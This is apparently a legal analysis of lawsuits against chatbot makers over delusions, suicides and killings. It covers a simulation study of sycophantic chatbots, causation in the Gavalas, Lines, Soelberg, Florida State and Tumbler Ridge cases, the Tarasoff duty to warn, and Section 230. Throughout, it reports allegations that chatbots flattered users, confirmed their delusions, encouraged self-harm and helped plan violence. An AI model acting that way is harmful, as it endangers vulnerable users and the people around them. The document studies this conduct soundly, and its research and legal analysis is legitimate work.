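Most of the evidence that chatbots cause delusions consists of individual cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 by late 2025, and that news reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. It also retells the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

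Case reports can show doctors a pattern worth investigating, and a detailed one can show the order of events, but they cannot show how often chatbots contribute to illness or whether a user would have become ill anyway. If 25 in 100,000 adults develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, then 25,000 of 100 million users will do so each year, many of them in the middle of a long conversation with a chatbot. Three hundred reported cases are far too few to be distinguished from that total, though they may be a small fraction of the real number. Individual cases also usually involve other possible causes. Torres is the most frequently cited example of a healthy man losing touch with reality, but he increased his use of ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and ketamine can itself distort perception.

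Health records can supply the missing comparison. A researcher with the records of a whole hospital system can count how many patients relapsed and check whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the relapse. This works only if someone recorded the chatbot use, and a psychiatrist who never asks about it will record nothing. Sewell Setzer's therapist, for example, did not know about the app. Records can also show that heavy users relapse more often without showing why.

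Tests with simulated patients avoid the problem of missing records because they involve no real patients. A researcher writes messages as someone becoming deluded might, sends the same messages to several models, and grades the replies. The results are good evidence of how a product behaves, and so of whether its design was defective or its maker careless, but they are poor evidence of causation because no one in the test can become ill.

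A randomised trial would be the best evidence, but no ethics board would let a researcher assign people with bipolar disorder to a chatbot expected to reinforce their delusions. Developers are in a better position because they often release an update to some users before others. If crises rose first among the people who got a more flattering model first, the users' own choices could not explain the difference. Only the developer has those data, so a plaintiff would have to obtain them in discovery.

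### A perfectly rational user

Chandra and colleagues studied no people at all. They simulated a user who is unsure whether some claim is true and who revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to change a probability in the light of new evidence. The conversation runs in rounds:

1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it.
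2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of data, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever will best support the opinion she has just given, and makes it up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply that favours the false belief therefore multiplies her odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, then once she has seen 12 more replies for the false belief than against it, her odds are

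1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1

and she is over 99 percent sure, which is where the researchers put the threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral. The process feeds itself, because each confirmation makes her more likely to voice the false belief in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will then confirm it again.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The other half became just as sure of the truth, because they happened to lean that way first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate of spiralling was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models give sycophantic replies 50 to 70 percent of the time.

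They then tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only true data caused fewer spirals but did not eliminate them, since it could still choose which truths to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. The informed user quickly distrusted a chatbot that flattered her constantly, but was more often fooled by one that flattered her about half the time or less.

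Gavalas's father can use this work to rebut any claim by Google that only a person who was already ill, or very foolish, could reason his way into a false belief with a chatbot's help, because a flawless reasoner can do it too. The model also has a rough equivalent of the thin-skulled plaintiff. With the same settings, a user who starts out 80 percent convinced of the false belief needs a lead of only 8 confirming replies to pass the threshold, rather than 12.

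The simulation proves much less about any real person. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the rates are not estimates of how many people will become deluded. Being 99 percent sure of something false is also not psychosis, which affects sleep, speech and behaviour as well as belief. The simulated user also learns about the world only from the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that a perfect reasoner sets an upper limit on how well humans could resist, but this holds only for humans who are equally cut off. A worse reasoner who can talk to a sceptical relative may be much harder to delude. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Gavalas* would reply that Jonathan Gavalas did become cut off, and that Gemini contributed by suggesting that he could not trust his own father. An expert could reasonably use the simulation to explain to a jury how a spiral might work,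 but not to say how likely it is that one caused his death.

### When illness drives the use

Developers have a good alternative explanation for almost any link between heavy use and illness, because people in crisis seek out chatbots. Someone who is manic sleeps less and talks more, and someone whose marriage is ending may be lonely at two in the morning, when friends are asleep but a chatbot is available. Use and illness would then rise together even if the conversations had no effect.

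The size of the illusion can be startling. Take 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are entering a mental-health crisis for unrelated reasons. Half of those in crisis use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10 percent of everyone else:

| | Heavy users | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,800 | 88,200 |
| Share in crisis | 9.3 percent | 1.1 percent |

In this example, heavy users are about eight times as likely to be in crisis, even though chatbots harm nobody. A study reporting such a ratio would seem to pass the doubling test in *Daubert* easily, but it would be worthless as proof of cause unless the researchers had dealt with this problem.

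This argument could hurt Lines's case because he used ChatGPT most intensely when he was already very ill. He says he is not religious outside manic episodes, which suggests that mania may give him religious ideas whoever he is talking to. His earlier history is probably the best test. If he had a manic episode in 2024 that passed in a few weeks without similar delusions or a suicide attempt, something new seems to have made the 2025 episode different, and ChatGPT is a candidate. If he also thought he was Jesus in 2024, OpenAI's argument is much stronger.

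But an illness can lead someone to use a chatbot, and that use can then worsen the illness, just as a depressed man may drink and become more depressed as a result. So a developer that proves the illness came first still has to persuade the jury that the conversations did not make it worse.

### What the chat logs can settle

In older mental injury cases, the jury had to reconstruct a person's state of mind from the accounts of relatives and doctors and the occasional letter. The plaintiff in a chatbot case often has a dated record of what both sides wrote. Gavalas's father found logs that filled 2,000 pages when printed. Lines survived and can testify, but people's memories of their own mania are unreliable. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that six months passed before he felt ready to read his logs.

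The chat logs can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea. In *Gavalas*, the family alleges that Gemini adopted a persona he "never requested or initiated". AI Law Wiki likewise reports that the chatbot began calling itself Xia, but the Wall Street Journal reports that Gavalas gave it that name. If he invented the character and Gemini adopted it, Google can argue that the delusion was his. The first use of the name in the transcript should settle who chose it.

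They also provide a baseline, because Lines's questions about weightlifting in 2023 show how he wrote when he was well. A psychiatrist could trace when his messages became longer and stranger and began to come later at night, then compare those dates with the dates of the chatbot's flattering replies. The changes would point to the illness if they regularly came before those replies, and to the chatbot if they came after.

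The most useful passages for a plaintiff are probably those in which the user expressed doubt. Lines told ChatGPT that he was afraid he was delusional. He still had enough insight to question his belief, and a reply that took the fear seriously might have sent him to his doctor. ChatGPT allegedly went on encouraging the belief. Gavalas's repeated statements that he was afraid of dying are similar. Neither exchange proves that a better reply would have worked, but a jury can judge the effect of a different reply at a specific moment much more easily than it can imagine two months without a chatbot.

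Gavalas died in order to join Gemini, and Lines wanted to "come home" to a ChatGPT that he took for God. It seems obvious that neither man could have held those beliefs without the product. A defence psychiatrist would answer that people have always formed delusions about whatever was around them, including radio and television, and that a man who was going to become psychotic anyway would have found another subject. That is a fair point about the cause of the psychosis but a weaker one about the cause of death, because some delusions are more dangerous than others. A man may live for years with the belief that his neighbours are listening through the wall, but believing that his wife is waiting for him on the other side of death gives him a reason to die. If Gemini turned the first kind of belief into the second, it was a factual cause of Gavalas's death even if he would have been ill regardless.

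The logs leave out everything that happened away from the screen, such as missed medicine, a quarrel or a bad night's sleep. They can also mislead when quoted selectively, since a lawyer with 2,000 pages to choose from can find passages to support almost any account. The companies' own safety records need interpretation too. IBTimes UK reports that Google's systems put 38 "sensitive query" markers on Gavalas's account, but the complaint, as quoted by CBS News, alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered". Perhaps the software labelled his messages but nothing happened as a result. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the family's lawyer did not know whether the worst conversations had ever reached a human reviewer.

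Logs also allow an experiment that a court could not run on a human adviser. An expert could feed Lines's messages to the same version of GPT-4o and to a version trained to be less agreeable, then compare the replies. The comparison would be reliable only for one reply at a time, because a different reply would have changed what Lines wrote next. The experiment also depends on OpenAI having kept the old model. Retiring a model from ChatGPT does not necessarily mean deleting it, so plaintiffs' lawyers would be wise to ask early for an order requiring OpenAI to preserve it.

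## The Soelberg, Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits: users who harm others

Gavalas, Lines and Wan suffered the harm themselves, but other plaintiffs allege that a chatbot made its user dangerous to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025, and her estate is suing OpenAI. The thin-skull rule is irrelevant to her death because no hidden weakness of hers made the harm worse.

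OpenAI also loses some of the defences it uses against its own users. Adams never accepted its terms of use, and nobody suggests that she was careless. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). OpenAI's best remaining arguments are that it owed her no duty and that her son's crime was a superseding cause.

### Two estates, two suits

Soelberg killed his mother, with whom he lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, and shortly afterwards killed himself. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. It allegedly confirmed his fear that his family was spying on him, told him he was not crazy, and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

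First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025, and its suit is one of the twelve coordinated cases. Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over his suicide. Both estates plead strict liability, negligence and wrongful death.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. ChatGPT might have caused Adams's death by encouraging violence towards others without causing Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. The warning claims could also come out differently, because they depend on which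 risks OpenAI knew or should have known about. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) adds that Seeborg accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law on when federal courts must defer. He let both suits proceed and did not consider whether OpenAI was liable in either.

Seeborg's distinction could have the strange result that the killer's estate recovers damages and his victim's does not. OpenAI's written rules on self-harm suggest that it expected suicidal users. If its records show no similar awareness of violence towards relatives, a jury could accept Lyons's warning claim for the killer's estate and reject the bank's for the victim's. The opposite could also happen, because the suicide rule may defeat Lyons's claim but does not apply to the bank's.

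Soelberg's illness still matters in his mother's case, because the bank has to prove that ChatGPT was a factual cause of the killing. Lyons's complaint describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". OpenAI can argue that, in that state, he might have killed his mother without any chatbot. The bank can probably answer this best with the chat logs, if they show that he trusted her until ChatGPT agreed that she was a threat.

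Soelberg's illness does not shift all the responsibility to OpenAI either. Section 41 of California's Civil Code makes people of unsound mind liable for the wrongs they commit, so a jury applying that law could hold both him and the company responsible.

### The Florida State shooting

A gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, and wounded several other people. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* reports that, according to court records cited in her complaint, Ikner had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over about 18 months. News4JAX (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT reinforced his beliefs, answered questions about guns and about how many deaths would attract national news coverage, and never flagged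 the conversations for human review. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. At least one survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued the company (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

OpenAI moved to dismiss Joshi's suit in September, and she replied that the company could not hide behind the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. By early December there was no report of a ruling on the motion. (Section 230 is a separate issue.)

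OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned. That argument is hard to sustain on a motion to dismiss, because Joshi alleges that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to expect an attack, as quoted by News From The States. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have read the conversations, but Joshi's claim does not require that anyone did. She pleads that ChatGPT either failed to connect the dots or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, and both are complaints about design.

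OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn, but Florida law may help Joshi. In *Garcia*, Conway found a duty under *McCain* regardless of what the defendants knew about Sewell Setzer. If the Tallahassee judge did the same, OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan would not defeat duty, though it could still matter to breach and proximate cause. But Conway's order is not binding, and Florida courts do not ordinarily require anyone to control a stranger's behaviour. OpenAI will therefore want to present the claim as being about its failure to stop Ikner, while Joshi will want to focus on the help its product gave Ikner.

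Joshi also pleads negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is unfit to have it. Lending a car to a drunk friend is the usual example. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable to the victim if it sells a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk.

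Under this theory, evidence that the user was unstable strengthens the victim's case, provided the supplier had reason to know about it. Joshi may have trouble applying the theory to ChatGPT, however, because a subscription is not a physical object and most of what a chatbot supplies is harmless even to an unstable person.

### When a crime is a superseding cause

Judges once treated deliberate crimes much as they treated suicide. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline in a Kentucky street, and the vapour exploded when a man struck a match. The state's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no duty to expect a crime.

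Few courts would now excuse a defendant merely because someone else committed a crime. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, as in the example of the unlocked warehouse, a crime is not a superseding cause if the risk of it is what made the defendant negligent. So the shop in *Kitchen* could not avoid liability by blaming the man with the rifle. The same court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a suit over the anthrax letters of 2001, and held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to keep it away from people who would use it to kill.

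A developer can reply that a chatbot is not a rifle or a deadly germ, and a general risk of crime is indeed not enough for liability. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man deliberately drove his car through a fence into a playground and killed two children. Their parents argued that the fence was too flimsy for a site beside a busy street. The California Supreme Court held that the childcare centre had no duty to protect the children from such a crime, even if it should have expected a driver to lose control by accident. In *James v. Meow Media*, the suit over a Kentucky school shooting, the Sixth Circuit likewise thought the leap from shooting characters on a screen, which millions of people do, to shooting classmates was too great.

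What a user tells a chatbot can affect whether its developer is negligent. Hunters and novelists ask how guns work, and a developer isn't negligent just because its model answers them. If one of them later commits murder, either the developer wasn't negligent or the murder is a superseding cause. The same answer may be negligent if the user has just described killing students, because he may do it. If that risk makes the answer negligent, his crime cannot be a superseding cause under section 449.

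This makes superseding cause a weaker defence than it looks. If a plaintiff proves that a reply was careless because of the risk of violence, that proof usually defeats the defence as well. Without it, the claim usually fails on breach. The important question in the Florida case is what Ikner had revealed to ChatGPT by the time it gave each answer.

Adams's estate has the better argument. A man who believes that his mother is trying to kill him may well attack her in what he thinks is self-defence, so violence against her is an obvious danger of agreeing with him. The estate does not have to show that ChatGPT suggested the attack.

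### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI knew

OpenAI knew much more about the attacker in British Columbia. In June 2025 it flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff discussed whether to tell the police. According to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the company decided not to because it reported users only when there was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

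Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The apology does not establish that the law required the company to do so.

Dozens of survivors and relatives have sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. It also alleges that the company designed an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

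OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada because the victims, the police and the mental-health providers are there, along with much of the evidence on causation, which a California court cannot compel them to produce (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The company also said that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's own mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026), which suggests it will argue that failures there contributed to the shooting. A Canadian court would probably apply British Columbian law, under which the American cases would be persuasive authority at most.

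OpenAI has also moved to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to report Van Rootselaar. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the company filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that in the motion OpenAI denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about the newer version of ChatGPT, said she would use another AI model, and cut her use by more than 90 percent.

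The fall in use is relevant to causation because it suggests that ChatGPT had less influence on her in the months before the attack. It does not rebut the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June. The refusals, like the crisis referrals in *Raine*, are evidence that OpenAI took care, but also that it had notice of the risk.

In the most recent ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs entirely sealed, although she allowed narrow redactions. She had not ruled on duty or on moving the case to Canada. But she described a central issue as how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs can use Van Rootselaar's vulnerability to show that OpenAI had reason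 to be careful, even though they are not suing for any harm to her.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

The psychotherapist's duty that OpenAI disclaims comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his therapist in 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the therapist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

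The California Supreme Court started from the rule that people generally have no duty to control another person or warn those he may hurt. It made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

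The campus police had also heard about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. Knowing about a danger was therefore not enough to create a duty to warn. This is the main difficulty for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, whose strongest evidence is of what OpenAI knew.

Plaintiffs face another obstacle if the court requires an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he was released. The county released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police and other parents. They lost because the offender had threatened no particular child. In 1985 California's legislature also limited therapists' liability to cases where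 a patient has made a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

A threat against one school might satisfy that test, but scenarios of gun violence with no place or target probably would not. Joshi would have even more trouble meeting it, because her husband was on campus that day for his catering job and nothing suggests that Ikner knew who he was. Adams fits *Tarasoff* much better, since she was a named person who lived with the user. So does the husband in a suit filed in November 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about him and then helped her plan his murder (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

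By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit them to, and four have adopted neither rule. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because it doubted that psychiatrists can predict violence.

Plaintiffs can avoid *Tarasoff* if they prove that the product made the user more dangerous. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, the California Supreme Court explained that a duty to protect requires a special relationship with the victim or the attacker only if the defendant did not help create the danger. The bank claims that ChatGPT created the danger to Adams. British Columbia's product design claim could work the same way, but its claim that OpenAI should have called the police requires a special relationship.

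### Should an AI company have a therapist's duty?

Lior, a law professor, thinks courts should consider a narrow version of the duty. AI companies may learn that a user is dangerous when nobody else does, and most already have software that looks for signs of danger. She also argues that a duty to report would be easier to impose on them than on therapists, who have to break professional confidentiality to report a patient. The duty would also let courts decide these cases as ordinary negligence, without settling whether a chatbot is a product.

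A developer will object that its relationship with users is not comparable to a therapist's, because it has never met them and cannot have them committed to hospital. But Poddar's therapist had little control over him either, since he was an outpatient and stopped attending after the police questioned him. Developers are probably closer to therapists in what people disclose to them, because some users tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. Even so, the *Tarasoff* court relied on a therapist's professional judgment about a patient, and a moderator who reads a few flagged messages has no similar training and no agreed standard to apply.

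Violence is also very hard to predict, so screening the users of a mass service would raise many false alarms. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning a serious attack. Software that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would flag 900 dangerous users and about 50,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers would help, but if they passed on 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones, the police would still hear about 2,500 harmless people along with 810 dangerous ones.

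Three false alarms for each real one might be tolerable if the police only telephoned. It would be much worse if they sent armed officers to the home of a harmless man who already believed the government was watching him. Therapists make mistakes too, but each has few enough patients to ask another question before calling anyone.

Privacy is a more difficult objection than Lior allows. Chatbot users do have less legal protection than patients. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The act also lets providers tell the authorities about emergencies that threaten someone's life. But users may still expect privacy. In September 2026, two users sued OpenAI, alleging that outside contractors review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of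 Private Chats*. A broad duty to detect violence would require a company to read more chats.

The dissent in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and that more violence could follow. Chatbot users can leave more easily than patients can. Someone who fears a report can switch to another company, or run a freely available model on his own computer, where nobody will see a threat or suggest that he get help. Closing an account carries a similar risk. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, but she came back under another account.

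The case for a duty is strongest when a company's staff have read a user's messages and concluded that the user is a serious danger to identifiable people. Reporting the user then requires no extra surveillance, and the reviewers have already ruled out most false alarms. But as Lior recognises, a company could avoid the duty by never reviewing messages. She expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, but they would then have to decide how much review is enough.

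Even this narrow duty might not cover Tumbler Ridge. Some of OpenAI's staff allegedly wanted to tell the police, but the company concluded that the danger was not immediate. A jury would have to decide whether that was reasonable. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later, and that depends on what the Canadian police could have done with the report. Telling the police may not be enough, since the campus police in *Tarasoff* knew about the threat and detained Poddar but then released him.

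## Section 230: does it cover what the model itself writes?

If Section 230 covered what ChatGPT writes, OpenAI would not need to argue about Van Rootselaar's threats or Adam Raine's history. Congress passed the law in 1996 to protect online services from suits over what their users post. As of early December 2026, no court was reported to have decided whether it also protects a company whose own software wrote the words. The statute's text makes that protection hard to argue for an original reply, but easier for a quotation or an accurate summary.

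### The text of the statute

In 1995 a New York trial judge held the online service Prodigy responsible, as a publisher, for an anonymous post on one of its message boards, partly because Prodigy screened users' posts. The ruling gave services a reason not to screen posts at all. Congress responded with section 230(c)(1), which forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

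Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The same information can therefore have several providers, and a service that is one of those providers has no Section 230 protection for that information.

In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit divided the defence into three parts. The defendant has to show that

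1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. someone else provided that information.

The Section 230 defence does not depend on who was injured. Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* lists *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), brought after a man sexually assaulted a 13-year-old girl he had met through the site. Her age was an obvious reason to expect more care from MySpace, but the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, so the judges never had to decide how much care she was owed. Warnings do not defeat the defence either. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), AOL was protected even though the plaintiff had repeatedly told it about the false posts. If Section 230 applied to ChatGPT's replies in the same way, the 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly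 flagged in *Raine* would not change the result.

### Roommates.com and material contribution

The third part of the test is the difficult one for chatbot companies, and the leading case on it is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people who wanted them. To join, users had to choose answers from menus about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. The site used those answers and users' stated preferences to decide which listings to show. It also had a blank box for additional comments. Two fair housing groups claimed that all of this was illegal discrimination.

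Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for a majority of the Ninth Circuit, held that a website helps to develop illegal content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Roommates.com had done so with its menus and searches, because it made users disclose the information and then sorted people by it. The comments box did not meet this test, since users could write what they liked in it. An ordinary search engine would not be responsible if somebody typed in a discriminatory search, because the engine would be a neutral tool.

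(Roommates.com won in the end. In 2012 the same court held that the housing laws did not apply to choosing someone to share a home. A company that loses the Section 230 defence can still win on the underlying claim.)

Under Kozinski's test, Section 230 seems not to protect most of the replies at issue in the chatbot suits. ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam Raine not to leave a sign of his plans where his family might find it. No other user had written that sentence, and the model itself supplied the urging his parents complain of. In Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI "is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law as members of the House, have also said that it does not cover generative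 AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later.

### The case for protecting the output

A developer could reply that the words come from other people, because a model learns to write from billions of pages by human authors. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* calls this the "remix" argument and rejects it where a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange words they have seen before and are still liable for libel. The argument is stronger when a model reproduces a passage from its training data almost word for word, because another author may then have provided the information.

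The developer could also argue that the user is responsible for the content. A chatbot writes only when prompted, and if a man types a libel about his neighbour and tells the model to repeat it, he has provided everything that makes the reply libellous. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who thinks it hard to justify liability where a company has "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". It also quotes Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators".

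Co-creation may not help the developer, though. Someone responsible "in part" for the content is still a provider of it, and a user who tricks a model usually writes only the prompt. Adam's claim that he was "building a character" may have persuaded ChatGPT to answer, but he didn't write the answer. Miers makes a good point about fairness, but it fits better under breach or comparative fault, where a jury can consider how good the safeguards were.

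The developer's best textual argument relies on the definition of "interactive computer service", which includes suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A language model arguably does all of those things, and if Congress meant to protect software that digests content, it must have expected the software to produce something. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this phrase but assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond it and is not protected.

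But the definition determines only who can use the defence, which is the first part of the test. It does not make the digested version someone else's information. If it did, a company could digest a harmless article into a libellous summary and not be liable for it.

A developer can still argue that its model is a neutral tool, because the same system answers a novelist and a man in a manic episode, and nobody at the company chose the words for either. In Roommates.com, Judge Kozinski treated an ordinary search engine as neutral because it added nothing to the discrimination in a user's search, but a chatbot writes nearly all the text. Its training may also bias its replies, since a sycophantic model is more likely to confirm a delusion than to question it. The developer can fairly say that it never required anyone to write anything harmful, as Roommates.com allegedly did, but that distinction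 matters less when the developer's own system wrote the harmful part.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the operator of a gossip site picked which defamatory posts to publish and added his own remarks beneath them. The Sixth Circuit protected him from liability for the posts. He was still the provider of his own remarks, but the plaintiff was not suing over them. A chatbot's reply is much more like his remarks than the posts.

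### Claims about design

A plaintiff can also contest the second part of the test by arguing that the claim does not treat the company as a publisher. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from the deaths of two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old in Wisconsin, whose car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash. The app had a filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. It also gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them. The parents alleged that many users believed they would get a reward for reaching 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this.

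The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. The parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product, and Snap could have made the product safer without changing or removing anything its users posted. Snap had also created the filter and the rewards itself. The judges said the parents could not have blamed Snap for other people's posts about driving fast.

Some claims against chatbot companies fit *Lemmon* easily, such as those about missing age checks or a failure to alert parents. So do some failure-to-warn claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a models' networking site that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims, because the site could have warned her without removing any user's content.

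*Lemmon* suggests that a system can be both a product and an interactive computer service, so treating a chatbot as a product may not weaken the first part of the defence. The parents in that case agreed that Snap provided such a service and still sued it as a manufacturer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, however, raises the possibility that companies will have to show that their systems are interactive computer services rather than products.

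But plaintiffs cannot avoid Section 230 just by calling a claim a design claim. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a boy died by suicide after other teenagers bullied him through an anonymous messaging app. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims that anonymity made the app defective, because the harm came from other users' messages. The court did let the family sue over the company's allegedly false promise to unmask and ban bullies.

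Courts disagree most about recommendation systems. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Facebook was still a publisher of other people's information when its algorithms suggested Hamas content to users. The same year, the Ninth Circuit decided *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, which concerned a man who died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl. He used heroin and had joined a group about it on a social network, which emailed him when a dealer answered his post. The court treated the site's recommendations and emails as neutral tools. It also held that the company owed him no duty of care, because features that treated all content alike had not created a risk of harm.

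The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had put a video of a dangerous "challenge" on the personal feed of a ten-year-old girl, who died trying it. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had described a platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression in *Moody*. The Third Circuit therefore concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, not information from another provider. Henson contrasts this with rulings from eight other federal circuits and an older ruling from the Third Circuit, although most of those cases did not involve recommendations.

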